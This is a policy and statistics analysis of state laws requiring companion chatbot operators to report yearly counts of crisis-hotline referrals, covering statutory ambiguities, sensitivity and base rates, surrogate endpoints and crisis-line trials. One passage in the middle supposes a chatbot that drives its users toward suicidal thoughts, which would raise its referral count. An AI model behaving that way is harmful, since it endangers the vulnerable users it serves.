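# What counts of chatbot crisis referrals can and cannot tell regulators about safety

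## What the laws require chatbot operators to count

A crisis referral is a message or banner from a chatbot that points the user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline or text line. In the United States that service is usually the 988 Lifeline, the national suicide and crisis line, reached by calling or texting 988. Since 2025 a growing number of states have required the makers of "companion chatbots" to issue these referrals to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. California, Oregon and Washington also require the companies to disclose how many referrals they issued over a year.

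That yearly number, the referral count, is the only figure about suicidal users that the three laws require a company to disclose. The first counts are due in 2027. Whether a large count is a good sign, a bad sign or neither depends first on what the company includes in it, which the statutes define only loosely.

### How a chatbot issues a referral

These laws use "operator" to mean the company that makes a chatbot available to users. An operator can produce a referral in two ways. The first is to run a classifier, a separate program that scores how likely each message is to express suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active planning). When the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the app displays a fixed banner with the hotline's number. The language model that writes the chatbot's replies need not be involved. The second is to train or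 instruct the model to include the hotline number in its reply when a user seems to be in danger. Many designs could combine the two, so a single message may produce both a banner and a reply containing the same number.

With a lower threshold, the banner reaches more people in danger, but also more people who are drafting a crime novel or quoting a song.

The choice between banner and reply also affects how easily an operator can count referrals. When a classifier triggers a banner, it can leave an entry in a log, and the operator can add up the entries. To count referrals in a model's replies, someone has to search the transcripts and decide whether a sentence like "a counselor might help" was a referral or merely advice. California's legislative staff seem to have had in mind the kind a classifier logs. *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis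 for a July hearing, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already ran systems to detect self-harm and suicidal ideation and routinely directed users to crisis resources. The committee's staff wrote that it was reasonable to assume these companies already tracked how often their systems raised such flags.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's law, the first of the three, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, narrowly limited video game characters and most stand-alone voice assistants. It can cover products that aren't sold as companions, and the lawyers Eichen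 and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. Referral counts may therefore come from products as different as a romantic role-play app and an assistant that people mostly use for email.

The requirements are in two sections of the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22602 contains the duty to refer. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers the user to crisis service providers "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

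Section 22603 contains the duty to report. Beginning July 1, 2027, an operator must send an annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, a unit of the state's Department of Public Health. The report has three parts:

- the number of times the operator issued a crisis referral notification under section 22602 in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols to detect, remove and respond to suicidal ideation by users;
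- its protocols to prohibit a chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

Since the count covers the preceding calendar year, the first one will describe 2026.

The report "shall include only the information listed" and may not contain identifiers or personal information about users. The word "only" also excludes figures that would put an operator's count in context, such as how many users it had or how many conversations its classifier flagged. An operator that wanted to share those figures would have to publish them somewhere else.

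The office must then post "data from a report" on its website. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart comparing the three states' clauses, takes this to mean aggregated data, though the word "aggregated" does not appear in the statute. If the office pooled the operators' numbers into a state total, nobody outside the office could learn anything about a particular chatbot from the posted data.

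Finally, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, an operator "shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This clause is odd because the section requires operators to report the number of notifications, but not how much suicidal ideation they measured. Perhaps the clause governs the detection that comes before a notification, which would make it a standard for classifiers. The statute does not define "evidence-based" or name a test that a classifier would have to pass.

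A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A missed referral can therefore cost an operator money, while the statute contains no penalty for making an unnecessary one.

### The two counts that came before

An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, would have required different counts. *SB 243*, Bennett's (2025) floor analysis of the July 3 version, lists two of them. Operators would have reported how many times they detected users exhibiting suicidal ideation, and how many times a companion chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user. They would also have undergone regular audits by an independent third party and published a summary of the results.

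By September 4 the bill no longer contained any of these provisions. Bennett's later analysis, also *SB 243* (2025), instead lists the count of referrals and the description of protocols, which is roughly what became law. The count of times a chatbot raised the subject of suicide was the only number in the bill that could have recorded a chatbot doing something wrong, and its nearest replacement is a description of the operator's protocol for preventing such responses. The count of detections would have measured what users did, as far as the operator's system could tell, while the count of referrals measures what the operator did.

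A regulator with counts of both detections and referrals could also have compared them. The comparison would have been useful because *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

The bill analyses don't explain why the legislature made the change. Bennett's September analysis lists the new provisions and still reprints a complaint about third-party audits, although the bill no longer included any. The complaint came from a coalition of trade groups including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argued that reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI models without much reduction in risk. The amendments moved in the direction industry had asked for,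 but there is only limited evidence that the legislature made them to satisfy the coalition. According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, withdrew their support over "industry-friendly exemptions". However, that phrase does not single out the reporting clause, and TechNet continued to oppose the bill.

The amendments also left the count without a justification of its own. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said that it would ensure that chatbots are safe and transparent and that companies are accountable for their products. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that sending the data to the state and making it public would increase accountability and transparency, and that audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework". At that point, however, the bill would have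 required companies to report detections and the times a chatbot raised suicide, with an auditor checking the data. Nobody seems to have explained since then how a count of referrals, without the auditor, serves the same purpose.

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a second companion chatbot bill, SB 1119, which brought back audits, but only for child safety. The bill is also called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must undergo independent child-safety audits. They must also refer children to crisis services, and if they determine that a threat is credible and imminent, they must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to 988 or a similar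 line. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027.

None of the new duties toward children changes the count. SB 1119 keeps the referral duty in section 22602 and leaves section 22603 unchanged, and the new duties are in a different chapter of the code. A banner shown to a fifteen-year-old may well satisfy both laws and be counted once. A notice to the child's parent is not a referral notification under section 22602, so the stronger of the two responses would not be counted.

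### Oregon, Washington and the other states

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 became law in March 2026 and take effect on January 1, 2027. *The Rest of the West*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, observes that they follow California's model closely enough that many operators will have to comply with all three laws. The table is based on the clauses that Gluck reproduces.

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
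|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator counts | Times it "issued a crisis service provider referral notification" | Times it "provided a referral" | "Crisis referral notifications issued to users" |
| Where the number goes | To the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts data from the report | On a public website, by December 31 each year | On the operator's website and inside the app |
| What calls for a referral | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders |
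| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |

The main difference is that operators in Oregon and Washington disclose their counts directly to the public, without going through a state office. Summaries of both laws get parts of this wrong. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, a statement by the Oregon crisis-line nonprofit Lines for Life, says the referral data goes to the Oregon Health Authority. An earlier version of the bill did require that, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. But by late February the bill had operators post the numbers on their own public websites (Nieubuurt, 2026, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*), and so does the enacted text. For Washington, Gluck's commentary says that California and Oregon require formal reports and Washington does not. That is fair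 about the format, but the Washington clause in the same chart includes the number of referral notifications from the preceding calendar year.

Read literally, that phrase about the preceding year means that a first disclosure made in 2027 under either law covers 2026, when neither state's duty to refer was yet in force.

Lines for Life, a crisis-line organization, also gives the most ambitious account of what the count is for. It says the count would create "a public record of whether platforms are connecting people to help" and let Oregon measure the real-world impact of the safeguards over time. This is the organization's view, not the legislature's, but the hope is natural and probably common. The count is not enough to fulfill it, because operators can count how often they displayed a hotline but do not have to report whether anyone was connected to help.

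Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), though its list has only eleven names: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All of these laws require a protocol for referring users in crisis, but a law can require referrals without requiring operators to count them, and MultiState does not identify which states require a count. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal ideation and make referrals, but the summary in Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) mentions no count. A Maryland bill, HB 952, would require operators to report "instances of crisis notifications" to a state suicide prevention office, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It had passed one chamber when Gluck and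 Fryc (2026) updated their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* in March. The safe figure for states that require a count is therefore three, though there may be more.

### What the texts leave undefined

The same user in the same danger can produce different counts, depending on how an app shows and logs its crisis banner. Suppose a user opens three conversations in one night and in each writes four messages about wanting to die. An app that shows a banner after every such message has issued twelve notifications. An app that pins one banner to the top of each conversation has issued three, or perhaps twelve if its log records every message that would have triggered the banner. An app that suppresses repeats for a day has issued one.

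None of the three laws specifies which of these numbers operators must report. The phrase "number of times" in the California and Oregon laws suggests counting events rather than people, as does "notifications issued" in Washington's, so a count of distinct users seems the least plausible reading. The wording doesn't indicate whether to count messages or conversations.

The laws also leave unclear what form a referral must take to count. California uses the word "notification", which fits a banner better than a sentence in a chatbot's reply. Yet an operator whose model reliably writes the 988 number into its replies could reasonably claim to have notified the user. Oregon's text fits a reply better, since it requires the companion itself to provide the referral, with contact information and a hyperlink for 988. Washington's law includes both kinds of wording. Its protocol clause covers "automated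 or human-mediated responses that refer users" to crisis resources, while its disclosure clause refers to notifications. An operator that counts only banners and one that counts both banners and replies could each defend its number. When an app shows both at once, the second operator must also decide whether to count one referral or two.

The laws also don't specify whether companies should count only referrals to users in the state. Each law applies to companies that make a chatbot available to users in the state, but the reporting clauses cover referrals the operator issued, without limiting them to those state residents received. A company could give California its worldwide total, its national total, or an estimate for Californians alone. The estimate for Californians is the most useful to a California office but the hardest to produce, because the company has to know where its users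 are.

Operators must also decide what sets off a referral. A user who "expresses" suicidal ideation might state a plan or might write "I don't see the point anymore". A user might also be worried about a friend or writing dialogue for a character. Washington alone defines self-harm, as intentional self-injury with or without the intent to cause death, but FPF points out that this still leaves operators unsure which signals they must identify, especially when they have to infer them from context. Because Washington includes eating disorders, the same app with the same users could have to count more referrals under Washington's law than under California's. A later California proposal is more exact. The version of AB 1988 in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026), from April 2026, covers statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to do harm, "as determined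 through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone".

California's count covers notifications issued "pursuant to Section 22602", which calls for a notification if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. On a strict reading, the operator should leave out a banner shown to a student who asks for help with an essay on suicide statistics, because the student has expressed none of these. But an operator that could reliably identify such banners would not have shown them, so in practice it will presumably count every banner.

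SB 243 does not direct the Office of Suicide Prevention to write a definition, a form or a method of counting, though the office may still settle some of these questions. According to Bennett's floor analyses, the Department of Public Health expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff, which does not suggest a plan to check the figures. California operators' first reports are not due until July 1, 2027, but they cover 2026. By the time any definition arrives, operators will have finished logging that year in whatever way suited them.

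### Terms for judging a referral system

Clear definitions would make the counts comparable. Judging how useful comparable counts would be still requires a few terms from medicine and statistics.

The referral count is a process measure, which records what a service did. An outcome measure records what happened to the person. A hospital, for example, reports a process measure when it counts the patients it screened for an illness and an outcome measure when it counts those who recovered. The referral count doesn't show whether the user called the hotline, told a parent, went to sleep or came to harm.

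The remaining terms describe how well a system identifies the people it is supposed to identify. If someone could know for certain which of a chatbot's users were at real risk during a year, they could sort every user into one of four groups: at risk and referred (A), at risk and not referred (B), not at risk but referred anyway (C), or not at risk and not referred (D). These groups define four ratios.

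- The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk: (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).
- Sensitivity is the share of users at risk whom the system refers: A / (A + B).
- The false-positive rate is the share of users not at risk whom the system refers anyway: C / (C + D).
- Precision is the share of referrals that went to users at risk: A / (A + C).

Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the system identifies, and precision is the share of banners that go to people who need them. A chatbot that showed the hotline number to every user would have perfect sensitivity but very low precision.

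All four ratios also work with conversations instead of users, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. They depend on knowing who was at risk, including users who never said so. Those users belong in group B, although an operator doesn't break the law by failing to refer them.

Even if the Office of Suicide Prevention cleared up every ambiguity in the statute and every operator counted each referred user exactly once, the reported number would be A + C, the people the system was built to find plus the people it referred by mistake. The report would not show how many people were in each group.

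## What can be inferred from a count alone

The numbers of correct and mistaken referrals in a count depend on how many people use the chatbot, how many of them are at risk, and how well the system identifies those who are. One equation connects these quantities to the count:

referrals = users × [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

The first product in the brackets is the share of all users who are at risk and get a referral, and the second is the share who are not at risk but get one. Multiplying their sum by the number of users gives the number of people referred. The equation assumes for now that the operator counts each referred person once.

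Epidemiologists use the same equation to work out how common a disease is when the only test for it makes mistakes. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to solve it for the base rate:

base rate = (share referred − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This only works for someone who already knows the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that without them, there are three unknowns and one piece of information, the share of tests that came back positive. A regulator with a referral count has four unknowns and one number, because a California operator does not report how many users it has. Researchers who test people for a disease at least know how many they tested.

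### Two systems with the same count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that two chatbots each have one million users, and that the same percentage, or 1,500 of each chatbot's users, are at risk. The first chatbot uses System A to decide whom to refer, and the second uses System B.

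| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| Users at risk who get a referral | 1,350 | 450 |
| Other users who get a referral | about 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| **Referral count** | **about 2,350** | **about 2,350** |
| Users at risk whom the system misses | 150 | 1,050 |
| Precision | about 57% | about 19% |

System B misses seven times as many people in danger as System A, but the two operators would report the same number of referrals. System B's false-positive rate is only nine hundredths of a percentage point higher, but across the 998,500 people who are not in danger, that difference produces about 900 extra mistaken referrals. These almost exactly offset the 900 people in danger whom System A refers and System B does not.

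Mistaken referrals make up so much of the total because the base rate is low. Lewis and Torgerson give the example of a cattle farm in north-east England, where bovine tuberculosis is rare. They estimate that just under 1% of the herd was infected. Even with a blood test that catches 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, only about one in five positive results on that farm would be correct.

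A regulator who also knew the number of users and the base rate could narrow the possibilities. With 2,350 people referred and only 1,500 at risk, at least 850 of those referred were not at risk, so precision can be at most 64%. Sensitivity could still be anything from zero to 100%, because the 2,350 might include everyone at risk or none of them.

Statisticians call this kind of reasoning partial identification. They work out the range of answers that fits the data, instead of assuming enough to get a single answer. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) applied it to counts of positive coronavirus tests. The ranges can be useful when researchers add outside knowledge. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) put limits on the accuracy of the tests and on who was likely to get one, and so could rule out, fairly early in the pandemic, that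 the virus was only about as deadly as flu. For chatbots, the outside knowledge would be evidence on sensitivity.

That evidence is hard to get from real use. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correcting for the test's errors, they estimated that 2.4% had HIV, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the study they used to check the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

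Checking chatbot referrals would require far bigger samples. If reviewers checked 10,000 users who were not at risk, they would expect to find 10 mistaken referrals under System A and 19 under System B, a difference barely large enough to tell the systems apart. The systems differ so much in sensitivity that reviewers could probably detect the difference by checking 30 users at risk, but they would need a random sample of about 20,000 users to find that many.

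### Messages, conversations or people

The equation counts people, but the state laws do not specify a unit of counting. Suppose each person at risk triggered four banners in each of three conversations, and each person referred by mistake triggered only one banner. System A's count would then be about 2,350 users, 5,000 conversations or 17,200 messages.

A regulator cannot work out how many people were involved by dividing the count by an average number of referrals per person, because the two groups may behave differently, as the table shows for the two example systems.

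| What the operator counts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Each referred user once | about 2,350 | about 2,350 |
| Every message, if users at risk trigger 12 banners each and others trigger one | about 17,200 | about 7,300 |
| Every message, if users at risk trigger one banner each and others trigger 12 | about 13,300 | about 23,200 |

The better system has the higher count in the second row and the lower count in the third, where most of the repeat banners go to people like a novelist who keeps returning to a suicidal character.

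OpenAI's own figures also depend on the unit. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, while its figure of 0.15% of weekly users counts only explicit signs. The two percentages therefore differ in what they count as a sign, as well as in unit.

The unit matters for accuracy too. Suppose an ordinary user sends 3,000 messages a year and a classifier's mistakes fall at random. To refer only 0.10% of the users who are not at risk in a year, as System A does, the classifier could misclassify at most one message in three million. If it misclassified one in 100,000, it would refer about 3% of them, or nearly 30,000 people. Real mistakes probably cluster among certain users, so fewer people would be affected. Even so, both example systems assume optimistically low false positive rates, and real annual counts may contain a much larger share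 of mistaken referrals.

### Why a count might rise or fall

Suppose an operator using System A reports 3,350 referrals the next year, 1,000 more than before. The operator could have gained 43% more users, the share of its users at risk could have risen from 0.15% to 0.26%, or the false-positive rate could have doubled to 0.20%, perhaps because the operator lowered the threshold for showing a banner. Better detection could not explain the rise, because System A was missing only 150 people at risk. For an operator using System B, though, an increase in sensitivity from 30% to 97% could explain nearly all of it. A regulator who saw only the two totals would not know which system the operator had started with.

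Each explanation for a rise has a counterpart for a fall, and different data would be needed to check each pair.

| Cause of a rise | Cause of a fall | Data that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| More users, or heavier use | Fewer users, or lighter use | Numbers of users and messages |
| More people arrive in distress | Fewer people arrive in distress | Results from an unchanged classifier on new users' first conversations |
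| Better detection | Worse detection | Sensitivity on the same set of test conversations, before and after |
| A looser threshold | A stricter threshold | Dates of threshold changes, and clinicians' review of a sample of referrals |
| The chatbot makes distress worse | The chatbot eases distress | A comparison of users assigned at random to different versions of the chatbot |

A count can also fall because the operator stops showing the same person a banner more than once, or because users learn which phrases trigger it and avoid them. Operators could also change the count deliberately.

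The most troubling case is the last row of the table, in which a chatbot drives some of its users toward suicidal thoughts. This raises the base rate, and the equation gives the same result whether those users were distressed when they arrived or became distressed while using the product. The operator would report more referrals, and a reader who took referrals as a sign of diligence would think more highly of the operator. To separate the two cases, an operator could randomly assign users to two versions of the chatbot and run the same classifier on both. The groups would be about equally distressed at the start, so a later difference between them would probably come from the chatbot.

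Hospitals have seen a count rise because detection improved. UMass Medical School's *Suicide risk can be intercepted in the emergency department, UMMS study finds* (2016) describes a project covering 236,791 emergency visits over five years. The share of patients whom staff screened for suicide risk rose from 26% to 84%, and the share of patients in whom they detected a risk rose from 2.9% to 5.7%. The obvious explanation is that staff asked more people, and the researchers could offer it because they had also recorded the screening rate.

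Chatbots change much faster than emergency departments do. On May 14, 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that help the model notice risk that builds up gradually, within one conversation or across several. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. These tests measured safe responses in general, so the effect on referrals could be larger or smaller. The announcement came in the middle of the first year that California's counts cover. If OpenAI reports a total for ChatGPT, it will combine months before and after the change, and comparing it with the 2027 total will partly compare two detection systems.

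### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

A regulator who knew all four quantities would still know only what the operator did, and would have to judge whether that can stand in for what happened to the users. Medicine has long faced the same problem. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) distinguishes process and outcome from structure, which is the setting of care, including equipment and staff qualifications. For a chatbot, the classifier and the written protocol are structure, and a referral is process.

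Donabedian thought that process may be more relevant than outcomes for judging whether doctors are practicing properly, because outcomes can take years to appear and depend on many things besides medical care. This is probably the best argument for a referral count, since an operator can control whether it shows someone a hotline number much more easily than whether that person survives the year. But Donabedian was thinking of assessors who judge whether the care was appropriate and complete. The equivalent would be to check whether the users who needed a referral got one, which can't be determined from a yearly total.

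He also described care as a chain in which each step is a means to the next, and argued that every link needs its own evidence. Inferences get weaker as the distance between two steps grows. For crisis referrals the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. A user in danger writes something that the system can detect.
2. The operator shows the user a referral.
3. The user contacts the crisis service.
4. A counselor answers.
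5. The conversation makes a suicide attempt less likely.

The count records step 2, and anyone who treats it as a measure of safety is assuming the rest.

Doctors often accept a process without direct proof that it helps. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of scanning the liver before colon cancer surgery, which is standard care although no randomized trial has examined it. A legislature could reasonably require referrals on the same kind of indirect evidence. But that would not mean that more referrals are better, just as a hospital that scans more livers isn't necessarily better at treating cancer.

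The emergency department project shows that a process can improve without improving the outcome. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,376 patients, followed for a year, who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts. The eight departments in the study first gave their usual care, then screened every patient, and finally combined screening with further help, including a safety plan and up to seven phone calls. Under usual care, 23% of the patients attempted suicide within the year. With screening alone, 22% did, which was not a significant difference. Yet screening had led staff to identify more people at risk, according to SPRC's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*. When the departments added the further help, 18% of patients attempted suicide.

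Miller and colleagues ran the phases in sequence and did not randomly assign patients to them, so other changes over those years could have affected the results. Screening is also closer to detection than to referral. Still, the second phase would have looked like a success if judged only by the number of patients identified.

Statisticians have a more formal test for when one measurement can replace another. A surrogate endpoint is what researchers measure in a trial in place of the result patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to Prentice's 1989 definition, which requires that a test for whether treatments differ on the surrogate also be a valid test for whether they differ on the true outcome.

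The referral count fails this test in the example of Systems A and B. The two systems have equal counts, but System A refers 900 more people in danger. If referrals help such people at all, System A's users should do better, and comparing the counts would not show this. If referrals don't help, the equal counts would not be misleading, but there would also be little reason to count referrals.

*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four conditions Prentice used to put the definition into practice. Here the intervention is an operator's whole set of suicide safeguards, the surrogate is the referral count, and the outcome is suicidal behavior among users.

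- **The intervention affects the outcome.** This depends partly on whether referring people to crisis lines works, which is a matter for trials and follow-up studies.
- **The intervention affects the surrogate.** This condition is easily met. An operator that introduces a referral system goes from no referrals to some.
- **The outcome depends on the surrogate.** The two are probably related, but in an unhelpful direction. A service with more users in danger will tend to have both more referrals and more suicide attempts.
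- **The surrogate accounts for the intervention's whole effect on the outcome.** This one fails. An operator could train its model to stop agreeing with a user's hopelessness, which might matter a great deal, without issuing one more referral.

Failing the fourth condition is not decisive, since few surrogates meet it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's conditions as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Weir and Taylor describe a less strict approach, in which researchers combine many trials and measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Using it here would require trials of several chatbot safeguards that recorded both referrals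 and later suicidal behavior. The operators' annual reports would not provide that data.

A surrogate that seems sensible can still mislead. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it based on this surrogate because people with these heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths.

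The closest evidence on public figures comes from Dutch hospitals. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) examines the figures that hospitals had to publish between 2011 and 2018 for breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement. Of 204 comparisons between a structure or process measure and an outcome, only 27 were statistically significant, and in 11 of those, hospitals that scored better on the measure had worse outcomes. Chance alone would produce about ten significant results. The relationship with outcomes was no stronger for changes within a hospital over time, or for the measures with the strongest research behind them.

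Giving antibiotics before hip surgery does prevent infections in individual patients, and Salampessy and colleagues do not conclude that such processes are useless. But a hospital with many infections may respond by following the antibiotic guidelines more carefully, so a good process score can accompany a bad outcome. Similarly, the chatbot service whose users are in the most danger could make the most referrals. Unlike referral counts, the Dutch process measures were percentages with standard definitions and came from data that had gone through a national quality check. Salampessy and colleagues still judged them unsuitable for informing the public about differences in outcomes.

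### Do missed users make the count inaccurate?

Hanson makes a different criticism in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. Hanson writes that language models recognize explicit statements of suicidal intent fairly well but are inconsistent with passive ideation. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without thinking about how or when. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson argues that because models miss cases like this, operators will likely struggle to produce accurate transparency reports.

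The premise seems right, but it does not make the report inaccurate. The laws require operators to report how many referrals they issued. System B's operator can report this number exactly even though the system misses 1,050 people in danger, because the count was never meant to include them. Missing them would make the report inaccurate only if the operator presented the count as an estimate of how many users were suicidal.

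Hanson says the reports are meant to help policymakers judge whether safety measures work, so on a more charitable reading, "accurate" may mean accurate for that purpose. In that case, the missed users matter a great deal. But inaccurate counts and missed users are still separate problems with different remedies. If the counts were inaccurate, the state could send auditors to check the operators' logs. An auditor could confirm every one of System B's referrals and still learn nothing about the 1,050 people it missed, because they don't appear in a log of referrals. Finding them would require reviewing the conversations that the system did not flag.

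Under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, operators disclose a yearly total, so false positives make the number larger without creating more reports to process. Hanson also worries that too many false reports could overwhelm reporting systems, which would be a real danger if operators had to report each user separately.

### What a bare count does show

A count above zero means that the operator has some way of issuing referrals and that it worked at least once during the year. This is modest evidence, but a written protocol alone would not provide it, because an operator can publish a protocol for a system it never switched on.

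A very low count on a large service can show that the system misses most users at risk. Suppose an operator with ten million users reports 40 referrals. If 0.15% of users are at risk, that is 15,000 people, and the system would have reached fewer than 0.3% of them even if every referral went to a different person in danger. If the true rate were ten times lower, the system would still have reached fewer than 3%. Any false positives among the 40 referrals would make these percentages even lower.

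A near-zero count may still have an innocent explanation. The operator might count only one kind of banner and leave out the referrals that its model writes into replies, or its users might rarely discuss their lives with the chatbot. So a near-zero count justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. To interpret the count, the regulator also needs at least a rough idea of the number of users, which is often public for a large service.

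High counts are less informative. If an operator with one million users reports that it referred 100,000 different people, most of those referrals were probably mistaken, unless its users are at extraordinary risk. If the operator instead reports 100,000 referral messages, they might involve far fewer people. The regulator could not learn from either count how many people the system missed.

Sharp changes from one year to the next also need explaining if the operator has kept the same definition. Chance would rarely move a count of 2,350 separate people by more than about 100, so a fall to 1,500 almost certainly has a cause. Message counts vary more, because a few users can add hundreds of entries. The regulator cannot tell from the total whether the operator lost users, raised its threshold or broke its classifier in a software update. The operator should have records that show which of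 these happened, and a sudden fall gives the regulator a specific reason to ask for them.

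## Trials and follow-up studies of referral to crisis lines

For a chatbot's referral to help, the user has to contact the crisis service and benefit from the contact. Researchers have studied both steps, though rarely together, and mostly on apps and websites simpler than a companion chatbot. A few trials have measured whether people make contact, with conflicting results. Many more studies have examined whether the contact helps, but most have no comparison group.

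### The Koko trial

Uptake is the share of people shown a referral who then contact the service. The best evidence that an operator can raise uptake comes from Koko, an app where anonymous users, most of them young, post about stressful situations and reply to each other. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions of the app as they signed up. A classifier then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators deciding the less certain cases.

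All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group received nothing more. Users in the treatment group also said how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others saw a menu of common reasons for not calling, and could tap a reason to read a short reply. For example, a user who feared that the police would come would read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

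Several hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had. A few sentences of reassurance seem to have raised the use of crisis services by about nine percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on a user's suicidal thoughts, plans, past attempts, level of risk or type of crisis, but the subgroups were too small to rule this out.

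The main weakness is that 59% of users never answered the follow-up question. If none of them had contacted a service, the figures would fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. (The paper gives the ratio of these figures as 1.20, but it is 1.27.) The answers are also self-reports to the app that had just encouraged people to seek help, and Morris is a co-founder of Koko.

The control group is more informative than the treatment group for judging a referral count, because it received a list of services, which is roughly what a chatbot's banner provides. The share of the control group that contacted a service could have been anywhere from 16%, if none of the users who did not respond contacted one, to 76%, if all of them did. It is also not clear that most of those who contacted a service used a telephone hotline. Among the control users who responded, 14.4% named a crisis text line, 4.6% named a suicide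 hotline, and 17.4% used a service that the researchers could not identify.

Koko also asked users whether the classifier had been right about them. About a third denied being in a crisis. Roughly half of these said the classifier had made a mistake, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. Among those who later answered the follow-up question, 40.7% of those who said it was a mistake and 47.8% of those who said they were writing about someone else reported using a crisis service, similar to the rate among other users. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some denials were inaccurate, perhaps because people feared the consequences of admitting to a crisis. If so, an operator can't measure the precision of its referrals simply by asking users whether the banner was a mistake.

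In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on social media, where many platforms automatically show hotline numbers to people who search for or post words such as "suicide". Their randomized trial tested a single-session intervention, a brief program completed in one sitting. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) built on this work in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. They describe the earlier trials as showing that brief automated interventions can increase the reported use of crisis services. Morris was also an author of the social media trial, so neither positive result is independent of Koko.

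### Two attempts to repeat the result

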